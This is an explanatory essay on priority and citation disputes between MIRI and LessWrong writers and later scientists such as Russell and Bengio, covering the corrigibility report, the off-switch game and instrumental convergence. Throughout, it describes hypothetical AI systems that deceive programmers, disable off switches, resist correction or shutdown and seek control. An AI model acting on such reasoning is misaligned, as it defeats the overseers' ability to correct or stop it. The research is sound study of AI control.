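# Credit and Citation Disputes Between AI Safety Forum Writers and Scientists Who Joined the Debate Later

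## Where the early arguments were published and what citation rules require

From about 2000, a small group of writers, few of whom held jobs in AI research, worked out many of the arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They published mostly on the web: on the public discussion site LessWrong, on the wiki-like site Arbital, and in reports of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded MIRI, wrote much of the material. Years later, several established scientists, including Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, began to make similar arguments in books, papers, essays and interviews, and reached a far larger public.

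Some people who knew the older material have complained. A few of the complaints are that a scientist used an idea without naming the person who had it first. Others are that a scientist proposed a solution without mentioning the flaws forum writers had already found in it. The usual answer is that nobody can expect a professor to search blog posts and comment threads that no referee has read. Judging a particular case depends on what kind of text the earlier one was, when the scientist entered the debate, and what academic custom requires of authors.

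### The forums, the reports and the journals

LessWrong opened in 2009. Yudkowsky moved his essays there from Overcoming Bias, a blog where he had written alongside the economist Robin Hanson, and other contributors soon joined him. The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 for technical posts, which also appear on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply. Arbital opened between the two, and Yudkowsky used it for long explanations of single problems in AI alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend).

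| Venue | Who could publish | Checking before publication | Address, date and author |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Anyone with an account | No referees; readers vote and comment afterwards | A link and a date for every post and comment; many pseudonyms |
| Alignment Forum | Approved members | No referees; the membership rule is the filter | As on LessWrong, with more real names |
| Arbital | Registered users, though Yudkowsky wrote most of the alignment pages | No referees | Pages changed over time; LessWrong's team took over the content in 2025 |
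| MIRI reports | MIRI's staff and collaborators | Comments from colleagues | Named authors and a year, on MIRI's own website |
| arXiv | Researchers with a suitable affiliation or an endorsement | Moderators check topic and form, not correctness | A permanent number and dated versions |
| Journals and refereed conferences | Anyone whose paper the editors or chairs accept | Usually two or more expert referees | A permanent published record |

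Neither the forums nor arXiv, the server where most machine learning papers first appear as preprints, has referees. But arXiv keeps every dated version of a paper online, while an author on LessWrong can rewrite a post years later under its original date, and Arbital's pages changed routinely. Anyone who claims priority (having stated an idea first) based on a forum text therefore ideally needs an archived copy, or replies from the time that quote the passage.

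The best objection to a LessWrong post may well be a comment below it by someone using a pseudonym. The comment has its own date and link, but a scientist working backwards through the bibliographies of journal articles would be unlikely to find it.

MIRI's reports looked more like ordinary research, and some of the organisation's work was peer-reviewed, though people disagreed at the time about how much. *Tumblr on MIRI*, an October 2014 post by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had once done odd jobs for MIRI, describes one such disagreement. His opponent, who had a doctorate in physics and worked in machine learning, counted six peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations on MIRI's publications page, covering the organisation's whole existence. The opponent thought this a dismal yield. Alexander answered that MIRI had mostly done outreach and strategic research until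 2013, and that no journal existed for the strategic research. Given that count, the early arguments cannot all be called "unpublished". Some had passed peer review, some had appeared at conferences, and a great many had done neither, so the discussion of each case has to consider the status of the text involved.

### Two ideas behind most of the cases

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. A system meant to prove theorems and one meant to run a factory will both do better if they keep running and have more computing power. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued for this claim in a 2008 conference paper, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it to a wide audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

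An AI system is *corrigible* if it does not resist being corrected or switched off. If instrumental convergence holds, a capable system will not be corrigible by default, because it cannot achieve its goals once it is switched off. The research problem is to build a system that pursues a goal competently and still lets people interrupt it or change the goal.

### When the scientists spoke up

Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig, came first. In spring 2014, he and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warned in a newspaper article that experts were not preparing for the arrival of superhuman AI. He developed his own position over the following years and set it out for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019).

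Bengio and Hinton, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, took up the subject publicly in 2023. In March, Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. At the start of May, Hinton announced that he had left Google to talk freely about the dangers. Later that month, Bengio published an essay on how AI systems could go rogue, and both men signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

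Scientists may encounter an idea before they publicly commit to it, as Russell's case illustrates. Alexander pointed out in *Tumblr on MIRI* that Russell and Norvig's textbook already spent three pages on the possibility that success in AI would end the human race, and cited a paper by Yudkowsky there. He also noted that Russell's website linked to MIRI and that Russell was due to attend its next workshop. Russell therefore knew of Yudkowsky and MIRI by 2014. This doesn't establish that he had read any particular post, but it makes ignorance a poor explanation for any general silence about them in his later work.

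### What counts as plagiarism

The US federal definition of plagiarism covers ideas as well as words. The Office of Research Integrity, which oversees the honesty of research funded by the Public Health Service, uses the definition in the *Plagiarism* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, which is taking "another person's ideas, processes, results, or words, without giving appropriate credit". In its guidance page *Plagiarism of ideas*, the office lists explanations, theories, conclusions, hypotheses and even metaphors as things that may count as ideas. Making superficial changes to a borrowed idea does not remove the need to credit it. The list fits the AI risk debate rather well, since much of what the early writers contributed was explanation and thought experiment, with few experimental results or theorems.

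This definition of plagiarism is current. The Office of Research Integrity (2024) updated its 2005 regulation, and under the final rule in the Federal Register (2024) all the new requirements apply from 1 January 2026. The central sentence has the same wording in the 2020 edition of the code, in the section *Research misconduct* (2020). But the new text adds that plagiarism does not include "authorship or credit disputes", such as those between former collaborators on a joint project. It is hard to tell from the wording how far this exclusion extends beyond collaborators, because any accusation of stealing an idea is in some sense a dispute about credit. The separate section *Research misconduct* (2024) also excludes honest error and differences of opinion.

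The federal rule covers research with Public Health Service support, so it did not legally bind the scientists here when, for example, Russell wrote a trade book or Hinton gave an interview. It still shows what researchers generally think they owe one another.

Professional societies in computing go further and apply their plagiarism rules to work that was never formally published. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) sets the rules of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language processing. It requires authors to acknowledge the original author and source of an idea explicitly. It also states that "work not formally published may still be plagiarized", and names preprints, tutorials, manuals and essays on the web. The Association for Computing Machinery has almost the same passage, which the Max Planck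 Institute for Intelligent Systems quotes in *Redefining plagiarism in the age of AI*. The two policies are not independent, since Cahill and her co-authors list the other association's policy among their sources. A LessWrong post is clearly an essay on the web, so under these policies a scientist who took an idea from one could not excuse the missing citation by saying that the post had never appeared in a journal.

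### Must authors know about work that nobody reviewed?

An author who never saw a post is in a different position from one who took an idea from it. The big machine learning conferences' instructions to authors and reviewers are lenient toward authors who never saw the post, though some are more lenient than others.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) told its reviewers for 2026 that authors "may be excused" for not knowing papers that exist only on arXiv. ICLR strongly encourages authors to cite such a paper if they do know of it, but a reviewer may not reject a submission for lacking a comparison with it. In its 2027 guidelines, ICLR also answers a question from authors about their own earlier preprint by saying that authors should cite all related work, which is less strict in that context than it sounds.

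ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to ACL's conferences, has a similar policy. It expects authors to cite all relevant refereed publications but excuses them for not knowing all unpublished work, especially if it is recent or rarely cited. It advises reviewers to treat a missing reference as a real fault only if the work was formally published at least three months before the deadline, and to list missing preprints as suggestions. Under ACL's *Reviewer Guidelines*, a reviewer who knows of an uncited preprint should still mention it to the authors but give them the benefit of the doubt.

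NeurIPS, the largest of these meetings, requires more. In its handbook for this year's conference, NeurIPS (2026) treats arXiv papers the same as papers in journals or proceedings. Any paper that influenced a submission counts as prior work, and authors must cite and discuss it. A separate rule protects authors from comparison with papers that came out after 1 March 2026, but the organisers say they will give extra scrutiny to submissions that closely resemble such papers, in case an influence has gone uncredited. NeurIPS also asks its reviewers whether a submission clearly explains, with relevant citations, how it differs from previous work.

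Researchers have a weak duty to search for earlier work outside refereed venues. Their duty to acknowledge a known influence is strong at NeurIPS and under ACL's plagiarism policy, but weaker in ICLR's advice to reviewers.

NeurIPS wrote its rule for papers, so it is unclear how its chairs would treat a blog post. The grace periods of two or three months do not cover an author who overlooked a post from 2010. That author would have to argue that the post was unrefereed and obscure. These are also the 2026 rules for conference submissions, and most of the disputed works are older, or are books and essays that no programme committee reviewed.

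### Withheld credit, rediscovery and revived proposals

People who say "We said this years ago" can mean several things, and they do not always make clear which.

A critic may accuse a scientist of withholding credit. To support this, the critic needs an earlier text with a reliable date that contains the same idea (the same topic is not enough), a later text that uses the idea without acknowledgement, and evidence that the scientist encountered the idea between the two. The last is usually the hardest to find. Good evidence would be a citation in another of the scientist's works, a thank-you note, a letter, or attendance at a workshop where the idea came up. Shared jargon is weaker evidence, because people can pick up a term without knowing who coined it. A scientist may also have found the idea through an intermediary. Alexander described Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as resting at least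 in part on MIRI's research and ideas, so a scientist who cites only Bostrom may be repeating a forum argument in good faith. Under ACL's definition, which requires citing the original source, that citation is inadequate if the scientist knew where Bostrom had found the argument, though most academics would probably accept it.

Alternatively, the scientist may have reached the idea alone. In a case of *independent rediscovery*, the forum writer keeps priority and the scientist is not at fault. Direct proof is rare because nobody can document not having read something, but dated drafts, a different route to the conclusion and different vocabulary all support the claim. Conferences allow for this. ECCV, a computer vision conference, asks authors to cite whatever inspired them but says it does not want to discourage similar ideas that people developed independently and at the same time.

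A working researcher could certainly have been unaware of the forums. The programmer Jeff Kaufman wrote in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) that many of the machine learning researchers he had talked to did not know of any effort to reduce risks from superintelligence. Others did, and associated it mainly with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI. One of them called a recruiting page that Yudkowsky wrote in 2003 "clearly written by a crank". These conversations were informal and are not evidence about Bengio or Hinton in particular, but they suggest that a scientist could have heard of the writers and decided not to read them.

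The remaining complaint is that a scientist revived a proposal without its known objections. The critic has to show that the old and new proposals are alike in the respect that matters, that somebody had already stated the objection, that it still applies to the new version, and that the new work leaves it unanswered. It doesn't matter what the scientist had read, because an author could cite every forum post on the subject without answering the objection, or cite none and still have noticed the problem and dealt with it. The weak duty to search is not much of a defense either, because an objection from a comment thread can be as damaging as one from a journal. ACL tells its reviewers to judge a paper on what they know about the subject, wherever they learned it.

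## Stuart Russell, the off switch and earlier work on corrigibility

Russell's case is the easiest to check, because he and his co-authors cited "Corrigibility", the MIRI report that preceded their work on switching AI systems off. It's harder to decide whether they answered the report, which had already considered the idea they would build on and rejected it in a couple of paragraphs.

### The shutdown problem

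In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, asked whether anyone could build a powerful AI system that has no incentive to resist correction. MIRI announced the report on 18 October 2014 in *New paper* (2014), and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published it among the papers from its January 2015 workshops. Russell, a professor at Berkeley, would therefore not easily have missed it.

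The paper "Corrigibility" sets at least four conditions for a corrigible system. The system must tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures if they break, or at least report the fault. Any new system it builds must also be corrigible.

Soares and colleagues reduced the problem to a single button. The agent pursues its normal goal until somebody presses the button, and then gets a reward for shutting down. They proved that if the reward is too low, the agent will make sacrifices to stop people pressing the button, for example by deceiving them. If the reward is too high, the agent will make sacrifices to get the button pressed, and it might do this by behaving so badly that its programmers want to stop it.

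One repair is to adjust the reward so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. Armstrong had developed this technique, *utility indifference*, and the report's version of it fails too. The agent won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make sure that the machines it builds also obey the button. It also has a reason to have the button pressed whenever its luck is bad. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so that watching the coin is worth 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Because the agent plans as if the button will never be pressed, it values this arrangement at 10. The report concluded that the shutdown problem had no known solution.

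Early in the report, they also dismissed some simpler proposals, including making the agent uncertain about its own utility function. They accepted that such an agent might change its apparent preferences as it learned, but argued that it would still resist if the programmers tried to correct a mistake in its rule for learning. In their example, the programmers tell an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, and assume that they can stop it by expressing their own dissatisfaction. The agent would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by turning it off.

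### Why an uncertain robot leaves its switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, describes a situation in which uncertainty can give a robot a reason to let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action that might help or harm the human, and it moves first. It can bypass her and act at once (by disabling its off switch, for instance), switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but, unlike her, doesn't know how good the action would be for her.

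Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains 4 by letting her use the switch, because her choice reveals whether the action is good.

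Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad. The proof requires the human's choice to depend on what is good for her. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and would have no positive reason to wait. The researchers compared that case to the indifference results in MIRI's report.

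If the robot is instead certain that the action is worth +10, and the human chooses wrongly one time in ten, waiting yields 0.9 × 10 = 9 and acting yields 10. The robot no longer has a reason to defer, and it does better if it disables the switch. The table shows the two remaining combinations.

| What the robot believes | How often the human errs | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for the human |
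|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.6, otherwise −10 | Never | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| +10 with probability 0.6, otherwise −10 | One time in ten | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| +10 for certain | Never | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| +10 for certain | One time in ten | 10 | 0 | 9 |

By the same arithmetic, if *p* is the robot's probability that the action is good and the human errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 10*p* − 1 and acting is worth 20*p* − 10. The robot stops deferring once *p* passes 0.9, when its confidence exceeds the human's reliability.

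"The Off-Switch Game" describes a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and argues that such a car shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. It also warns designers not to make a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, because the robot will then be less useful to the people it serves. In the paper's simulations, this loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

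The game is a small example of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), a framework that the same four researchers published in 2016. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from somebody's behaviour what reward they seem to be pursuing. In the cooperative version, the robot and the human both act to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the robot has to learn about it from what she does. Later papers use the broader term *assistance games*.

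### When the robot has finished learning

A robot that starts out uncertain may become certain by watching people, which puts it in the position shown in the last row of the table. The uncertainty approach is meant to make the robot let people switch it off because they know something about its true goal that it doesn't. The Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference* objects that the robot can usually do better by studying people until it knows what they know, after which it has no further reason to defer to them.

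The robot may not even keep the switch working while it learns. For the uncertain robot with a human who errs one time in ten, waiting for her decision is worth 5, but the robot gets 6 if it can disable the switch, discover the action's value in some other way and then decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated this in their conclusion. They called it an important limitation that their model's only source of information is the human's decision, and said that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn, and then choose.

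If the robot really has learned what the human wants, it serves her better by overruling her mistakes, as the car does with the toddler. The danger is that the robot could be certain and wrong. Scott Alexander gave an example in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley.) He imagined an AI that people thought they had programmed to pursue their preferences, but that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It isn't quite sure which colour that is, but it is certain that it should make paperclips.

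The drug example in MIRI's report works the same way. The agent is uncertain whether to use opiates or stimulants, but nobody can use that uncertainty to correct the instruction itself. Alexander presented the Arbital article as MIRI's response to Russell's centre, and it may well have been, but much of the objection was already in print two years before the off-switch game.

### Carey's sign error

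Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) turned the objection into a worked model. MIRI supported the research, which Carey addressed directly to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

In his example, the human's preferences depend on an unknown quantity that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The robot is uncertain about this quantity, as the theory recommends. But there is a one-in-ten chance that the programmers have written a plus sign instead of a minus sign in the formula that turns the quantity into a reward, and the robot doesn't know that such a mistake is possible. Under the correct formula, a risky action is worth 2 if the quantity is 0 and −50 if it is 1. Under the faulty formula, it is worth 2 if the quantity is 0 and 54 if it is 1. A safe alternative is worth 1 under either formula. A robot with the faulty formula will therefore take the risky action no matter what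 it learns about the quantity or what the human recommends.

In 5% of cases the formula is faulty and the quantity is 1, and the human then loses 50, which lowers her average result by 2.5. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2 to her, so her expected result can't be positive whatever she does. Giving her the option to order a shutdown doesn't help, because her order can only teach the robot about the unknown quantity, and under the faulty formula, carrying on scores higher than stopping for either value.

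Carey then tried hard-coding the robot to stop on command. This works, and the human can now get an average of 0.9, but a faulty robot will avoid the place where the button operates if it can find a route around it. Carey also considered a large reward for shutting down, but then the correctly programmed robot shuts down as well and achieves nothing. A simple form of utility indifference works only if avoiding the button lowers the robot's reward, because a faulty robot will avoid it for even a trivial benefit.

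He argued that the off-switch theorem assumes the robot has correct beliefs about the human's reward, but that people need a shutdown button when everything else has failed. Unless programmers can get every relevant part of the model right, he wrote, the theorems "are no substitute for a working shutdown button". He wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would still work if the rest of the system contained large errors. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL, so he wasn't rejecting Russell's framework.

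*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long academic research agenda, takes its definition of corrigibility from MIRI's report and cites Carey for the warning that an AI system may still be incorrigible if its designers specify its uncertainty badly.

### Answers from Russell and his group

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed the effects of "model misspecification" (errors in the robot's built-in assumptions) as future work, so they knew the question was open. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) contains part of an answer. It proposes three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Russell also advises designers to give some probability, however small, to every logically possible preference.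 A robot built on this advice would avoid the failure of Alexander's paperclip AI, which rules out humans' true preferences before it starts learning.

The advice is hard to follow, and Russell seems to have known it. Alexander's *Book Review* retells an example from the book in which a robot gathers excellent evidence that a person values paperclips at 80 cents, but she values them at 80 cents only on weekends and at 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never considered that possibility, no amount of evidence will lead it to the truth. If it considers every possibility of this kind, it will never learn anything more general than what she wants at one minute in one room. Russell admitted that there was "no working example" of an AI that solves such problems. Two years earlier, Carey had made the related point that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so real designers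 will have to use approximations, each of which may introduce an error.

*Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a LessWrong review by someone who had spent two summers working at Russell's centre, quotes the Arbital article and points readers to Carey's paper. The reviewer thought Russell "partially addresses" fully updated deference with his advice about keeping possibilities open. But even if the robot's model left nothing out, the reviewer couldn't see what would stop the robot from working out the human's behaviour completely and then refusing correction. The reviewer allowed that this might be fine if people could be really confident that the robot had extracted their true preferences. The reviewer also suspected that Russell had more to say than he put in a book for the general public.

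Russell's centre later returned to the off-switch game. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In one of its examples, a robot is helping somebody delete files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the robot knows whether it has obtained the old or the new type of code. Old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. New code is worth −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer, and +5 on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

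If the robot always asks for permission, the human can't tell which code she is approving. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the robot runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So a robot with exactly the right goal, working for a perfectly rational person, sometimes does best by acting without asking her.

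Garber and colleagues also proved that the robot never needs to defer if it observes everything the human observes. This theorem, from Russell's own group, is close to the Arbital objection. The obvious remedies can also backfire. In some games, giving the human more information makes the robot defer less. Garber and colleagues did not claim to have a fix. They listed Carey's work among the follow-ups to the original game.

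Researchers were still working on the problem this summer. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers, in a section on incorrigibility, the case where every action that is best for the human's true goal is also best for some rival goal. It proves that the robot then can't become certain of the true goal by watching the human take one of those actions, even if she is perfectly rational. A robot may therefore learn all it can from an observation and still not know what she wants.

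### How forum readers received *Human Compatible*

Alexander told his readers that "if you've been paying attention, much of the book will be retreading old material", but he went on to praise the book rather than complain about credit. He thought it mattered as an "artifact" proving that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing books about. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had served this purpose earlier, but Bostrom was a philosopher, and Alexander preferred to have a more recent book by an expert in the field. He was also impressed that Russell had made the subject sound so normal that he could imagine his mother nodding along.

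Alexander thought some of *Human Compatible* was new. He expected the chapters on Russell's research to excite people who had read Bostrom and then stopped following the subject, because Bostrom had explained why the control problem would be hard and Russell's laboratory had since made progress on it. He also linked to a criticism of CIRL by Yudkowsky. He noticed that the book's index has an entry for his blog, Slate Star Codex, listing three pages. Russell evidently read some informal writing on the subject and was willing to name it.

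The LessWrong reviewer valued the book for similar reasons, calling it "a key tool for outreach". The review opens with endorsements from Bengio and Judea Pearl, another Turing Award winner. Pearl said Russell had converted him, and contrasted Russell, a leading authority on AI, with "outside alarmists and futurists". Some of those who made the argument first might have taken offence at the contrast, but the reviewer quoted it as a sign of how persuasive Russell had been.

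The sharpest remark about Russell's relations with the forums came from a commenter on this review, who wondered why he gave so few technical details of his plans and had so little contact with technical safety researchers. Even graduate students at his centre apparently knew little about his approach. Another commenter replied that Russell had spent the time talking to academics and policymakers and writing the book. The first commenter was complaining about a lack of communication, and did not suggest that Russell had used anyone's ideas without credit.

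### Bill Hibbard's earlier paper

Bill Hibbard did publish a point-by-point comparison between the book and his own earlier work. *“Human Compatible” and “Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors”* (Hibbard, 2019) compares Russell's three principles with a paper Hibbard gave at AGI-12, a 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence. Hibbard had been making proposals about AI and human welfare since 2001 and was already known to the MIRI circle. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had given his 2012 paper a prize for the best safety paper at the conference. By his own account, people had since largely forgotten it.

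The match is fairly close. Hibbard's agent maximises a sum of the values that it estimates each human assigns to outcomes. It starts with no information about those values, so Hibbard split it into two stages. The first learns a model of the world and of each person's preferences without acting, and the second then takes over and acts. The agent learns about preferences by interacting with people. Hibbard found smaller parallels too. Russell wrote that a machine could in principle learn a separate model of preferences for each of the billions of people on Earth, and Hibbard's agent does this, also in principle. Russell suggested that people might watch films of possible future lives and say which they preferred. Hibbard's agent has its models of people rate interactive visualisations of possible futures.

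Hibbard's agent, however, finishes a stage of learning before it acts, whereas the robot in the off-switch game learns from a human who can interrupt it. The game's main result is the reason the robot has to let her interrupt it, and nothing in Hibbard's comparison corresponds to that.

Hibbard called the book "great" and wrote that he saw the agreement as "a form of vindication for my ideas". He did not say that Russell should have cited him. He did write that a weakness of his own 2012 paper was that it did not cite research on inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had helped to found in the late 1990s. Hibbard combined the principles seven years before the book, but the method for learning preferences was Russell's long before Hibbard's paper.

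### What Russell's group borrowed and what it added

The reference lists of the three main papers show who credited whom.

| Paper | Omohundro | Bostrom | Yudkowsky and MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues, *Corrigibility* | "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) | "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) and *Superintelligence* (2014) | Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, *The Off-Switch Game* | "The Basic AI Drives" | None | *Corrigibility* |
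| Carey, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* | None | None | *Corrigibility* |

"The Off-Switch Game" cites only 13 works, and it discusses the MIRI report in its introduction, its analysis of the game and its review of related work. It calls its model "similar in spirit" to MIRI's shutdown problem and credits Omohundro with the argument about self-preservation. It takes the problem and the word "corrigible" from earlier writers, whom it names. The paper did not withhold credit, and neither Carey, Hibbard, Alexander nor the LessWrong reviewer accused Russell of doing so.

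People around MIRI also credited Russell. Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda for MIRI, relied on a 2014 piece of his for the key technical obstacles to specifying a safe objective. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of the local research meetings MIRI sponsored. It extends the original result from Russell's group to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error.

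Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added the idea of treating the human's decision whether to press the off switch as evidence, and proved when that evidence is worth waiting for. The more general idea of a machine that is uncertain about its values and learns them is older. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) described an agent that updates a probability distribution over values as information comes in, and cited a 2011 paper by Dewey for the suggestion that machines might learn moral facts. The off-switch paper cites neither. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues probably didn't need either paper, because inverse reinforcement learning already gave them a machine that infers somebody's goals from behaviour. Independent development is the most plausible explanation for the overlap.

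Russell's group is more open to criticism for how it described the MIRI report. The off-switch paper says the report had found a way to make agents corrigible by leaving them indifferent to the switch, but Soares and colleagues had found that indifference fails several of their own tests. The paper then presents the robot's uncertainty about utility as the key difference between the two approaches. It gives no indication that Soares and colleagues had discussed such uncertainty and given a reason to think it wouldn't be enough.

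The complaint that Russell's group revived a proposal without its known objection is partly right. The objection was on the second page of a paper they cited, it applied to their proposal, and they didn't mention it. In the group's defence, the MIRI researchers had made their case briefly, with an example they themselves called overly simplistic, and had described the idea as "easily seen to be unsatisfactory". The off-switch theorem shows that this dismissal was too quick, because uncertainty does give a robot a reason to accept shutdown if its model of the human is right. It took Carey's paper to show in detail what happens if the model is wrong. He noted that his difficulties "parallel those discussed by Soares et al." but didn't elaborate.

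## The argument that AI will seek control, as restated by Bengio and Hinton

Russell's group credited Omohundro when it used the argument that machines have reason to preserve themselves. Bengio and Hinton brought much the same argument to a wider public in 2023 without attributing it to anyone. Bengio had encountered it years earlier in a public debate with Russell, but it is less clear how Hinton came to it.

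### Bengio's hypotheses and claims

In May 2023, Bengio set out his argument in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* as two definitions, two hypotheses and three claims. He defined a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. He defined an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets and tries to achieve its own goals, which may be subgoals of something people asked for.

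Hypothesis 1 is that human-level intelligence is possible because brains are biological machines. Bengio treats this as scientific consensus. Alan Turing defended the possibility of thinking machines in 1950 and answered many objections to it.

Bengio's Hypothesis 2 is that a computer able to learn as well as a human would generally surpass humans, because many copies can pool what they learn and each can read the whole internet. Turing suggested something like this in a 1951 lecture. He expected thinking machines to overtake people quickly, partly because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and he thought they would eventually take control. In 1965, his wartime colleague I. J. Good added that a machine smarter than any human could design still better machines. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a list of digital advantages very close to Bengio's,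 including easy copying and shared memories. Bengio adds evidence from his own field, citing two engineering papers on training networks across many computers.

Claim 1, which follows from the two hypotheses, is that people could build an autonomous, goal-directed AI that is smarter than they are. Claim 2 is that such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. In Bengio's example, people ask an AI to fix climate change without making clear enough what counts as harm, and it designs a virus that kills much of the population. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

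Claim 2 also assumes that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Bostrom called this the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* makes the related point that an AI might neither love nor hate people but still have another use for their atoms. Bengio wrote that humans might "become a resource or obstacle".

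Claim 3 is that somebody could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as the principles of superintelligence are known. Its only new premise is that nobody has solved alignment. As evidence, Bengio mentions "over two decades of work in AI safety" and links to Wikipedia. In 2003, two decades before the essay, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hibbard and a handful of others made up most of the field. Bengio was therefore relying on their lack of success without naming them.

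These claims establish only that a rogue AI is possible, so Bengio adds several ways one might appear. The simplest is that someone who wants to kill a great many people builds it on purpose, once the method is public and the hardware is cheap. (In his chapter, Yudkowsky jokes that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months.) Competition might also favour systems that are more autonomous and better at deceiving people, or an AI might adopt a dangerous subgoal that nobody intended.

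Some forum readers noticed that Bengio didn't explain how a rogue AI would defeat people with powerful AI systems of their own. Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI treats the step from a misaligned system to a catastrophe as a separate premise, which makes that step easier to dispute.

### Who first argued that machines would seek control

Bengio argues that being able to understand and control its environment helps an agent achieve many different goals, so the agent will tend to adopt control as a subgoal. He gives the example of an imagined AI that turns most of the planet into computing infrastructure to do better at some task.

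The example is much older than the essay. Russell and Norvig's textbook credits Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, with the idea of a program that tries to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and takes over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. Yudkowsky described almost the same disaster in *Creating Friendly AI*, a 2001 report for the organisation that became MIRI. But people can't work out from one example which subgoals to expect in general.

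Omohundro made the general argument in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He assumed an agent that has preferences over outcomes and chooses actions it expects to satisfy them. Such an agent has reason to improve itself, because a more capable version will achieve more. It has reason to prevent changes to its preferences, because a future self with other preferences would work toward something else. It also has reason to protect itself and gather resources. Omohundro's example was a robot that only wants to play chess but will resist being turned off unless its designers take special precautions. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they would appear unless something explicitly counteracted them.

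In "The Superintelligent Will", Bostrom cited Omohundro and named the idea *instrumental convergence*. He listed five means that agents would share: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Alexander Turner and colleagues later formalized part of this in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021). They proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most of the rewards one could give an agent make it best to keep options open, which usually means not getting switched off. Turner had posted early versions on LessWrong.

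Omohundro therefore has the best claim to priority for the general argument, although Yudkowsky had published an example of it seven years earlier. Nobody needed to search a forum to find a source for this idea, because "The Basic AI Drives" appeared in conference proceedings, "The Superintelligent Will" in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*, and Yudkowsky's chapter in a book from Oxford University Press.

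### The sources Bengio named

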